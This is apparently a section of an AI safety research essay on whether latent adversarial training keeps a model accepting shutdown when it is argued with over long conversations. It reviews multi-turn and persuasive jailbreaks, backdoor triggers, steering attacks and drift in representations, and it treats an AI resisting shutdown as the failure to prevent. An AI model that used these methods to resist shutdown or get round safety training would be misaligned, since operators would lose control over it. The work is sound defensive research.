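Even if its values were measured, that table would cover only one page of argument followed by a two-sentence notice. Someone trying to talk a model out of accepting a shutdown can also argue for twenty turns, answering each objection and building on each concession. By then, different directions may matter in the model's activations as it reads the operator's notice.

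Write s(h) for the log-odds that the model resists when the activations on the notice are h. A small latent attack δ changes them by about

$$\nabla s(h)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient ∇s(h) is the direction in which resistance rises fastest, and it depends on h. Suppose training on the short notice has made the model ignore pushes along u, the gradient's direction in that setting. If twenty turns of argument rotate the gradient by 60°, its component along u is only half its length, and the model has not been trained to ignore the rest. If the gradient reverses, the dangerous push is along −u, a direction there was no reason to use in attacks on the short notice.

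Evidence on whether directions keep their meaning over a long conversation comes mostly from factual questions, role-play, harmful requests and conversations about consciousness, and none of it measures a model's commitment to oversight.

### A factuality direction that flips

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. They wrote yes-or-no questions, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often, and gave the model each question with each answer filled in. They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the answer token. The regression gives an answer a high score φ if its activations resemble those of true answers.

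Their first direction was fragile. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and added two questions with reversed answers, the direction's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and its scores reversed too. The direction may have tracked the answer expected in context, which is usually the true one. To rule this out, they fitted a new direction on a mix of ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to separate true from false in both.

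They summarise the separation with a margin score, where a⁺ is the true answer to a question q and a⁻ the false one:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_{q}\big[\phi(q,a^+)-\phi(q,a^-)\big]$$

If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 4, the question subtracts 5.

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two pre-written conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive throughout for generic questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. The accuracy of the model's own answers changed similarly.

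| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness are debatable, which is one reason they included the chakras. They got a similar result when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying one.

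The reversal appears in roughly every layer where the direction can be read, starting about a third of the way through the network, which would be around layer 11 in a 32-layer model. Casper and colleagues attack layer 4, so their attacks may act before anything like this direction has formed. Three of the four layers that Sheshadri and colleagues attack in their jailbreak experiments come after layer 11.

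The representation can also reverse within a message or two. In a scripted argument between two language models over whether they are conscious, the margin rose and fell as Gemma took each side in turn. Lampinen and colleagues also extended the chakras conversation with one exchange in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin moved well back towards the true answers but stayed below zero.

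Fiction had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and a story about a conscious model with Gemma's name changed it somewhat more. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma, and the 4B version changed little, perhaps because it uses context poorly. If larger models shift more, results from the 7B and 8B models commonly used in latent adversarial training could understate the problem.

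### Did the direction change, or did the claims move?

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role and represents claims in whatever way suits that role. This fits well with the swings during the scripted argument and with the weak effect of stories, where the model narrates events without taking part. Another explanation is that the conversation changes what the model believes. Bigelow and colleagues propose that context adds evidence for a concept, in which case beliefs can also reverse quickly when the evidence does. The two explanations are hard to tell apart if the belief is "I am speaking as someone who is conscious".

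The shutdown case might show whether the model has changed its view or has merely been arguing one side of a debate. If it has only been arguing a side, it may return to its original commitment once an operator ends the debate and gives formal notice, whereas a model whose view had changed would still resist. In the chakras conversation, the added exchange had a result between these two, undoing much of the change but not all of it.

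Neither explanation implies that the direction changed its meaning. After both conversations, generic truths and falsehoods were still on the correct sides of it. The simplest description is that the direction still meant roughly "true" and the model had moved a few claims across it. If so, latent adversarial training against pushes along a direction could still work late in a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) also suggests this. It fits a probe, a simple classifier on activations, at the first turn and leaves it unchanged after the user speaks again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept.

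A steering experiment in the appendix to Lampinen and colleagues' paper gives better evidence for a change of meaning. They fitted a direction, separate from the factuality direction, that predicts whether the correct answer is "yes" from the token just before the answer. With no conversation, steering along it pushed the model towards "yes" on every question. After the chakras conversation, the same steering pushed answers about chakras towards "no". This reversal would defeat training on short prompts, but it happened in only one of the two conversations. Steering had similar effects before and after the conversation about consciousness. As Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment also doesn't show that the factuality direction causes anything, because that direction comes from a different token.

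We can't use these results to calculate how far the activations are from an attacked ball. The regression's score is φ = w·h + b, so an answer whose score falls from 4 to −4 has moved 8/‖w‖ along w, which is 2 units if ‖w‖ is 4 and 80 units if ‖w‖ is 0.1. The margin also stays the same if both answers' scores shift equally, and the consciousness conversation did push all the answers somewhat towards "false". The margin could therefore stay the same or reverse whether or not the activations left the ball.

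Training can also rotate directions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines models fine-tuned into personas with the beliefs of a particular era. A truth direction from the original model picked up less of the persona's beliefs than one refitted on the fine-tuned model, because the direction had rotated. Latent adversarial training is also fine-tuning, so it could rotate directions too.

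### Drifting away from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked a direction related more to character than to facts. They had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters answer the same 240 questions while playing 275 roles, such as editor and ghost. They computed the axis by subtracting the average activations in these roles from those of the ordinary assistant. They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another language model as the user.

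All three models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The philosophical conversations are the closest thing in this research to a debate about shutdown. In typical messages that caused drift, the user accused the model of hedging or demanded that it describe its inner experience.

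Drift along the axis made bad behaviour possible but did not guarantee it. In a separate test, the model's position on the axis after one turn in a role correlated moderately with its rate of harmful answers in the next turn (r = 0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. A model could also resist a shutdown while staying close to the assistant end, since a conscientious assistant might write sober objections about transition risks.

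An embedding of the latest user message, a vector that summarises its meaning, explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis. This correlation can't separate the message's influence from that of earlier turns, because earlier turns also shape what the user says next. If earlier turns hardly matter, developers could attack activations on late messages taken from long debates without including the rest of the debate.

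In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Crescendo, a jailbreak that approaches a harmful request through a series of innocent-looking questions. They trained probes on single exchanges, and these told harmful from benign text with over 99% accuracy on new single exchanges. They then tested the probes on the final replies of five successful Crescendo conversations, keeping the final exchange fixed and varying how many earlier turns came before it. The probes classified fewer and fewer tokens as harmful as earlier turns were added, usually with a sharp drop at the first one. The words of the reply were the same each time, so the history changed how the model represented them. They also found that a defence built on single exchanges transferred poorly to these conversations.

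Pasting the whole conversation into a single user message gave almost the same readings. The readings apparently depend on the accumulated text rather than on speakers taking turns, so a long written argument might affect them as much as a long debate. This is slightly at odds with the role-play explanation, under which the model's own part in the exchange should matter, although the Crescendo conversations involve no obvious role.

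Some directions keep their meaning as a conversation continues. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses a refusal signal to detect harmful requests. Detection fell only from 93.0% to 89.5% when the request followed a harmless question on a related topic and the model's reply. This is a mild test, however, because it adds only one friendly exchange, in which nobody tries to change the model's mind.

Lu and colleagues provide a harder test with activation capping, which stops a model from drifting too far along the axis:

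$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here v is the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 10 and the activation's position is 4, capping adds 6 along the axis. If the position is above 10, nothing changes. Capping at several layers cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on ability tests. It also worked in long conversations. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. The ordinary model encouraged the user, while the capped model hedged and suggested healthier behaviour.

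The axis came from answers to single questions, yet it still affected behaviour after a long and emotional exchange. This is the best evidence here that a direction found in short contexts can still work in long ones, though it rests on a few case studies. The axis also captures only a small part of what a conversation does to the activations. The main role directions together account for 19% to 34% of the variation across ordinary chat replies, and the axis is only one of them.

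### Ten rounds of persuasion

Unlike these studies, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has one model argue with another over many rounds and then checks what the listener does. The researchers tested four models, using 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model accepted and another refused. They asked for the model's view, had another model debate it or try to persuade it, and asked again. The persuader used one of five techniques: facts, social norms, shared values, empathy or the endorsement of respected figures. To measure behaviour, the researchers gave the model a task in which its choice of action implied a position. The table gives the percentage of cases that changed, and its persuasion columns cover only the facts technique.

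| Model | View, debate | View, persuasion | Behaviour, debate | Behaviour, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 40.0 | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 23.9 | 25.0 |

These percentages include changes in either direction. Claude often refused the unsafe requests and tended to persuade its partner that they were harmful, so some of the changes were towards caution. A large shift therefore shows that a model's position is easy to change, but not necessarily that argument weakens its commitments.

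In GPT-5 and Claude, stated views changed mostly in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew from two rounds to ten. A model might therefore concede early that a shutdown would be wrong but start to obstruct it only much later. Training with targeted latent attacks usually uses a written reply to a single prompt. Even if it makes the model say the right thing, it may have little effect on what the model does in round ten.

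The technique affected GPT-5's stated views, which changed in 61% to 73% of cases, but it had no detectable effect on behaviour in the two models. This is mildly encouraging for effect coverage, though Geng and colleagues measured only outputs.

In a separate experiment, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words with no one arguing with them. Grok 4 changed its stated view on 27.2% of political questions. On a smaller set, masking the 200 sentences most relevant to each question left its shift after conservative texts at 90%. Relevance was measured by semantic similarity, which may have missed some sentences that mattered. Still, the result suggests that a text's general slant can cause much of the shift, in which case a latent attack would have no short list of reasons to imitate.

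### Does the drift stop?

A model's drift from where it started may settle at a stable level during a conversation instead of continuing to grow, as Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue in *Drift No More?* (2025). They compared a model's next-token probabilities at each turn with those of GPT-4.1, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user asked for a more conversational tone or a personal anecdote. In another, they played shop and airline customers with fixed goals. Over eight to ten turns, the divergence rose and fell but did not keep growing.

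To find the level at which it settles, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t$$

They interpret a negative b as a restoring force, which pulls the model back when it has drifted far. The equilibrium is then −a/b, which is about 20.4 for Llama-3.1-8B on the rewriting task.

The negative slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would appear even if the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average. A high draw would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted line would have a slope of −1 and explain half of the variation. Two of the three models without reminders come very close to this, with slopes of −0.96 and −1.05, and the line explains 49% of the variation in both. These fits support a stable level over a few turns, but they don't show that anything would return a persuaded model to that level.

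Reminding the model of its goal lowered the average divergence in the customer task by 6% to 12%. In the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium fell for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B. The slope for the 8B model with reminders was −2.44, which would multiply any deviation from that equilibrium by −1.44 at each turn, so the equilibrium is unstable.

*Model vs. User* (2026) comes closer to testing persuasion than these tasks, in which nobody was trying to win an argument. In its conversations, the steering favours one value and the user pushes towards another. In one such trade-off, between self-direction and security, two of three models expressed the steered value strongly at first, but that expression weakened well before the end. If a conversation does settle, it may settle on the value the user favours.

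A plateau would still help latent adversarial training, because if the displacement stops growing after ten turns, attacks that cover ten turns may also cover forty. But the displacement could level off far outside the attacks' budget.

### Attacking activations inside the conversation

The obvious remedy is to run the latent attacks after a conversation instead of on a bare request. If c is a conversation that ends just before the operator's notice x, the objective becomes

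$$\min_\theta \sum_{c}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x\mid c)+\delta,\;c),\,y\big)$$

where g can also draw on the activations of c, which a bare request lacks. Each ball now surrounds a state that a real conversation has produced, and the search follows the gradient as it is at that point in the debate.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs latent attacks inside long persuasive dialogues. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* allows sequences of 2,048 tokens in training and tests on prompts with 24 or 32 demonstrations, but those prompts are meant to extract information and contain no arguments. *X-Boundary* (2025) trains a model to keep harmful and safe representations apart, which cuts the success of one multi-turn jailbreak by more than 40%. This shows that training on activations can help against multi-turn jailbreaks, but the paper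 doesn't test whether latent attacks would help too.

The closest parallel is *DIAL* (2026), a method that learns from single exchanges to steer a model's activations at every token, for instance to make it write about a given concept. In a ten-turn conversation, the effect weakened, and the overall score at turn 10 was 0.75. Putting one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests, with no other change, kept the score between 1.33 and 1.49 across all ten turns.

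Unrelated turns might therefore help latent attacks too, at least with problems caused by length alone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that even random filler text can make safety behaviour less consistent. But the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues observed depended on content. Their conversations about chakras and consciousness hardly moved the generic questions, so moving whatever represents the legitimacy of a shutdown probably requires conversations about shutdown rather than filler about cooking.

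Replayed conversations had much the same effect as real ones, so a developer could write debates about oversight once, or have a model write them, and reuse them in every training run. Choosing y is harder. In a replayed debate, the model may already have said that the shutdown is wrong. The good answer then has to accept the shutdown anyway, perhaps by withdrawing that claim, while keeping any practical warning that was sound.

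Training on long conversations takes a lot of compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that training probes on long contexts took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. A better probe design trained only on short contexts had an error of 2.53%, close to the 2.38% achieved with long-context training. Latent attacks can avoid some repeated computation if δ changes only the notice, because δ then can't affect the activations of the conversation before it. The program can compute those activations once and reuse them in every step of the search, although the weight update still has to account for the whole conversation.

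Training on short inputs might be enough. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) makes that case for optimised suffixes, training on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and testing on suffixes of up to 120. This may not carry over to conversations, because a longer conversation can change the subject, the model's role and what the model has already conceded, while a longer suffix gives the attacker more tokens to optimise.

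Before running attacks inside long conversations, a developer could check whether they are worth running. They would compute the gradient ∇s on the operator's notice alone, then after 5, 10 and 20 turns of debate, and measure the angle between the first gradient and each later one. Gradients are noisy, so the angle between the gradients for two wordings of the notice, with no debate, would serve as a baseline. If 20 turns of debate rotate the gradient no more than a change of wording does, the case for attacks inside long conversations is weak.

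## Whether resistance to latent attacks carries over to persuasive text

The angle between two gradients can help a developer aim latent attacks, but the developer needs a test of training coverage to find out whether the trained model keeps its position when someone argues with it. Researchers have run such tests mostly with harmful requests, and also with planted triggers and factual questions. Only some of the text in these tests is meant to persuade.

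### Early tests on unfamiliar attacks

Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier and then tested it on images altered by 18 attacks not used in training. LAT improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to these attacks by 68% more than training on altered pixels did. Most versions trained on altered pixels became more vulnerable to the new attacks.

The results were weaker in their test with text, which used a classifier that flags descriptions of people being injured. The attacks were passages people had written to fool such classifiers, and LAT improved the trade-off by only 1.1% more than training on perturbed word embeddings. Unlike many later attacks on chat models, these passages were readable, but they contained no arguments. Casper and colleagues also chose the layer to attack by trying several, so these results are for LAT at a well-chosen layer.

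Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes entrenched the triggers planted in Llama-2, regardless of the method used. This is a warning against relying on ordinary test results. The outcome depended partly on when training stopped. A team led by Hubinger had similarly found that adversarial training could strengthen the hidden behaviour of a model that acted harmfully whenever the prompt suggested that the year was 2024. So if a developer trains a model on calm shutdown notices and it accepts them more and more readily, it may still have become easier to argue into resisting shutdown.

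### Naming the bad behaviour

Training with targeted attacks worked much better against triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a keyword. They fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, then repeated the training with latent attacks added. A separate model scored the answers to prompts containing the keyword, giving safer answers higher scores. For one keyword, the score was −12.9 before fine-tuning, −8.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.7 after fine-tuning with latent attacks. For another, the scores were −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0. That last model scored 3.9 without the keyword, so the keyword still made its answers less safe.

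The main version of this training used neither the keywords nor guesses at them. The latent attacks targeted harmful answers from a separate dataset, and knowing roughly what the bad behaviour looked like was enough, even without knowing what triggered it. This is encouraging for persuasion, because a developer can describe resistance to shutdown without predicting the arguments that might lead to it. But the result may not carry over, because a planted keyword acts much like Jermyn's switch, while a page of argument may work by accumulating reasons.

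A test of unlearning more closely resembles giving a model a page of text to read. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2 to forget the Harry Potter books, then put summaries of the books in the prompt and scored how familiar the model seemed with the series. The score was 0.116 without LAT and 0.039 with it, so LAT made readable text less effective at bringing back familiarity that training had suppressed. However, the summaries supplied facts and didn't urge the model to do anything.

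The experiments on harmful requests compared the original Llama-3-8B with two trained versions. One had refusal training, which makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. The other had refusal training plus attacks on the input embeddings and four later layers. The table gives the percentage of attempts that a grading model counted as successful.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
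|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Readable prompts revised by another model (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Forced opening of the reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Optimised tokens (AutoPrompt) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Optimised suffix (greedy coordinate gradient) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples with an optimised suffix | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

PAIR is the closest of these attacks to persuasion, because a second language model writes the prompts in ordinary language and revises them based on the target's answers. It can use any trick that works, including role-play, so only some of its prompts make an argument. It was also the only attack that succeeded more often after refusal training alone.

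Adding the embedding and latent attacks then cut the success of both PAIR and optimised suffixes by 77%, from 14.3% to 3.3% for PAIR and from 3.9% to 0.9% for the suffixes. The attacks on activations therefore seem to have helped about equally against readable and unreadable prompts, and PAIR was harder to stop because refusal training had left it with a higher success rate. The Llama-3 experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the later layers, because no version had embedding attacks without LAT.

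An untargeted variant did about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, and much worse against forced openings and optimised suffixes. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report a large difference for PAIR, so there is no sign that naming the harmful answer matters especially for readable text, although it clearly matters for some other inputs.

These percentages depend heavily on the grader. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 was 8.9% with one grading model and 54.0% with another. After checking some results by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that even the stricter grader was often wrong when it recorded a success, in some cases more than half the time. The comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

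They also tried to break the trained model by hand and found it fairly difficult. One approach that worked was to start with a friendly question about history and drift into a request for instructions. It used no pressure or argument and looked nothing like the harmful requests in training.

### Persuasive rewordings

*MixAT* (2025) includes a more direct test, again with harmful requests. One of its attacks, a method by Zeng and colleagues, rewords a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. The paper compares LAT with training on embedding attacks (Xhonneux and colleagues, 2024) and with its own method, which mixes embedding attacks with persuasive rewordings. The next table gives the percentage of 40 requests for which each attack got a harmful answer from Llama-3-8B. The last column gives the percentage for which at least one of seven attacks succeeded.

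| Training | Persuasive rewording | PAIR | Optimised suffix | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 |
| Embedding attacks | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 |
| LAT, released model | 22.5 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| LAT, retrained | 30.0 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 67.5 |
| Persuasive rewordings only | 2.5 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 70.0 |
| Mixed | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 |

Before LAT, optimised suffixes worked on 19 of the 40 requests and persuasive rewordings worked on 18. On the released LAT model, the suffixes worked on none and the rewordings still worked on nine. LAT therefore gave real protection against persuasion, but less than it gave against suffixes.

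The pattern also holds for the other models that *MixAT* trained with LAT, which include two versions of Zephyr-7B and one of Qwen2.5-14B. Across all five LAT-trained models, the success rate of persuasive rewordings fell by a relative 29% to 66%, and that of optimised suffixes by 47% to 100%. The fall was larger for suffixes in every model, but the difference was small in Qwen, where rewordings still succeeded on 30.0% of requests and suffixes on 27.5%.

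Training with embedding attacks left a wider gap. In Llama-3, it cut the success rate of suffix attacks from 47.5% to 7.5% but did nothing against PAIR. One plausible reason is that optimised suffixes also come from a gradient search, so they may exploit the same weaknesses that the search over embeddings finds, while PAIR's readable prompts have to work through what their words mean. But the LAT recipe also includes refusal training, and in the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues it was refusal training that fared badly against PAIR. *MixAT* compares the trained model only with the original, so we can't tell from its results which part of the recipe failed against PAIR.

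The exact figures are uncertain. In three runs against a Zephyr model trained with embedding attacks, the PAIR attack succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of requests. The success rate of persuasive rewordings varied less, from 22.5% to 40.0%, and was 38.3% in a larger test with 240 requests. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the robustness of the released LAT model with its public code, and they had an interest in their own method doing better, so the LAT models they retrained may be less robust than LAT can make them.

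Attacks on the released Llama-3 LAT model succeeded more often when they were adapted to it. PAIR prompts written for three versions of Zephyr succeeded on 5.0% to 7.5% of requests, but prompts written for the LAT model itself succeeded on 20.0%. For TAP, a similar attack, the success rate rose from at most 2.5% to 10.0%. Testing with a fixed list of prompts would therefore have made the model look several times safer than it was. Someone arguing with a model can also adapt, by dropping a point that failed and pressing one that the model partly accepted, so testing a model on a fixed page of moral argument could understate the risk in the same way.

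### Starting the attack from real text

Training on rewordings alone almost entirely stopped persuasive rewordings from working on Llama-3, but suffixes worked slightly more often than before. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding real text wasn't enough by itself, even against text like the training data. Persuasive rewordings still succeeded on 35.0% of requests and PAIR on 92.5%.

The mixed method instead starts its perturbations from the rewordings. If R(x) is the set of persuasive rewordings of a request x, it searches the set

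$$\{x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

where x′ + δ means the word embeddings of x′ with a small change added. By default half of the training batches start from a rewording and half from the plain request. Each ball in the first half surrounds a point that real persuasive text has already reached. The method doesn't need to measure a displacement, because it starts at the persuasive text, however far away that is.

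Another version of Llama-3 was trained on rewordings and on perturbed plain requests, but never on perturbed rewordings. PAIR succeeded on 25.0% of requests against this version, compared with 2.5% for the mixed method, which combined the two. Neither training set included PAIR prompts. The extra protection thus came from searching for perturbations around the persuasive text, which is good evidence that which text the perturbations start from can matter as much as whether they are used at all.

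Including a small share of real text in training made Zephyr much more resistant to persuasive rewordings. They succeeded on 47.5% of requests when no training batches started from rewordings, 12.5% when a tenth did, and 2.5% when three-tenths did. Training Llama-3-8B this way took an hour and 40 minutes, compared with an hour and 25 minutes for LAT on the same hardware, and generating the rewordings cost less than a dollar.

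The researchers also had to recompute the attacks as the model changed during training. When they computed them only once, on the original Llama-3, at least one test attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests, compared with 25.0% when they recomputed them. The same would probably apply to arguments about shutdown. An argument that persuaded the model before training may stop working halfway through, while another starts to work, so a developer would have to keep looking for arguments that still succeed.

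For harmful requests, then, training on real persuasive text closes much of the gap that attacks on activations leave. The test somewhat favors the mixed method, because its persuasive rewordings use the same 40 strategies as those in training. PAIR and TAP are fairer tests, and the mixed method did well on both. However, the method perturbs the input embeddings, before an argument can affect the activations at later tokens. A closer test of LAT would start latent attacks from the activations that persuasive text produces at layers such as 8 or 16. *MixAT* doesn't report that combination.

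### Resisting text but not steering

LAT has also produced a model that completely resists one text attack but not an attack on its activations. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and a LAT-trained version on 572 harmful requests. Their text attack forces the reply to open with a word that usually introduces a helpful answer. Their steering attack removes the refusal direction from the activations. The table shows the share of requests that each model appeared to answer.

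| Model | No attack | Forced opening | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| LAT-trained version | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

If the 572 requests are a fair sample, zero successes imply that the true success rate is probably below 3/572, or about 0.5%. Steering still worked more than 90% of the time, so the model could resist this text without resisting every internal push. A model could therefore also resist persuasive arguments even if a strong push along the right direction would make it abandon its commitment.

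The steering result doesn't show that LAT failed at its own task either. Steering acts on every token, including those the model writes, whereas targeted LAT usually perturbs only the prompt tokens. The steering vector also doesn't have to stay within the perturbation budget. It may have been longer than any perturbation used in training, or it may have been within the budget but at a point that the search for attacks never reached. Mishra and colleagues don't compare its length with the budget, so both explanations remain possible.

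The scoring was crude because it counted any reply that lacked certain refusal phrases as a success, so gibberish or an evasive answer under steering could count too. The text attack's zero success rate was also measured with only one opening word. In the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, forced openings still succeeded 6.8% of the time after LAT, though with different requests and a different grader.

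A forced opening also gives the model no reasons to comply. It skips the point where the model would normally start to refuse, and training can fix that by teaching the model to refuse a few words later. An argument instead tries to change which answer seems right to the model, without constraining how the response begins. Success against forced openings is therefore weak evidence about resistance to arguments, even for harmful requests.

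### Training on the displacement itself

LAT leaves an argument's displacement as it is and tries to make the later layers tolerate changes of that kind. A developer could instead try to shrink the displacement. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, do this with pairs of prompts. One prompt is plain, and the other contains the same question or request along with a cue that ought to make no difference, such as a user's mistaken opinion. Their activation consistency training minimises

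$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\,\big\|f_\theta(x\mid a)_{t,\ell}-f_{\theta_0}(x)_{t,\ell}\big\|^2$$

where a is the cue, t and ℓ run over the matching tokens at the end of the two prompts and over all layers, θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the weights in training. At the start of training the two sets of weights are equal, and the loss is exactly the average squared length of the displacement. The attacks in this method come from real text, and no search for δ is involved.

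Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked that matching activations would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong suggestion, and replaced its activations with those from the question alone. Replacing them at every layer and every prompt token raised the share of questions on which the model resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%. Replacing them only at layer 20 raised it to 65%, or 43% of the full gain. Replacing activations at one layer evidently left much of the suggestion's influence in place, which supports attacking several layers at once if LAT is to imitate such a suggestion.

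They compared this method with output consistency training, which uses the model's outputs rather than its activations and teaches it to answer a prompt with the cue as it answered the same prompt without it. In the table, the first three columns of figures show the percentage of cases in which the model resisted a user's wrong suggestion, and the last three show the percentage in which jailbreaks got it to answer harmful requests.

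| Model | Resisted, before | Activation training | Output training | Jailbroken, before | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

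Output training and activation training did about equally well against suggestions from users, but output training did far better against jailbreaks in every model. Using both at once in Gemini gave no further improvement, although the activation loss was much smaller than the output loss and may have had little effect.

Part of the difference on jailbreaks probably comes from the cue's position. Activation training compares activations only on the tokens that both prompts share at the end. If a jailbreak adds text after the harmful request, the prompts may share little more than an end marker, so the loss covers almost no tokens. Irpan and colleagues tried matching all positions, but training became unstable. An argument placed before the operator's notice would suit the method better, because both prompts would then end with the whole notice.

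Output training taught Gemma 3 4B to disregard wrong suggestions, even though the distance between its activations with and without the suggestion grew during that training. The model resisted slightly more often than it did after activation training, which reduced this distance but hardly improved the loss that output training minimises.

This is the clearest evidence here that state coverage and training coverage can differ. A developer who measured displacement before and after output training would have concluded that the model was becoming more suggestible, when it was becoming less so. The extra distance may lie in directions that don't affect the answer, or later layers may use it to detect the cue and reduce its effect. Irpan and colleagues don't say which. In either case, a large displacement is poor evidence that an argument will succeed, at least for questions of fact.

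Their cues also contain little argument. A user who says "I like answer A" gives no reason for A. The suggested answer was wrong in both training and testing, so a model could have done well by distrusting every suggestion, as with the correction that Sun and colleagues trained. Accuracy on plain questions stayed about the same or rose slightly in most of the Gemma models, but that doesn't rule out this strategy.

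In jailbreaks that asked for role-play, the version of Gemini with activation training more often stayed in character while withholding the dangerous information, and it explained its refusals more fully. The version with output training tended to refuse flatly. This is only an impression Irpan and colleagues formed from reading transcripts. But if it holds for arguments about oversight, activation training may have an advantage that attack success rates don't measure, because a good reply to such an argument engages with it and still accepts the decision.

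### Refusing a request and keeping a commitment

None of these experiments gives a LAT-trained model reasons to resist oversight or abandon its values, and none tests one in a long persuasive conversation. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues, *MixAT* and Mishra and colleagues tested harmful requests, mostly in a single prompt. Applying their results to the shutdown case requires treating refusing a harmful request as a stand-in for keeping a commitment.

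Refusal training with latent attacks may even make a model more likely to give in to an argument against oversight. The training makes a model readier to refuse when something in its activations suggests harm, which is the right response to a request for help with a bomb. But to keep its commitment to oversight, the model has to accept the shutdown notice and finish the notes. The operator's page of moral argument describes the shutdown as harmful to patients. A model with this training might resist the argument, or it might treat the notice as another harmful request and refuse it. We can't tell from a drop in jailbreaks which of these would happen, and phrase matching of the kind Mishra and colleagues used would count refusing the notice as a success for the training.

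Arguments should also have more influence on how a model responds to a shutdown than on whether it gives harmful instructions. When someone asks for bomb-making instructions, the right answer hardly ever depends on how well they argue, so every successful attack counts as a failure. But if someone tells the model that a shutdown notice is forged and shows that it came from an outsider's account, the model should check with its real operator before acting on the notice. If someone warns that the next system can't read the patients' records, the model should change only the handover notes. A model can also reasonably come to think that a shutdown is a mistake, say so once, and cooperate anyway.

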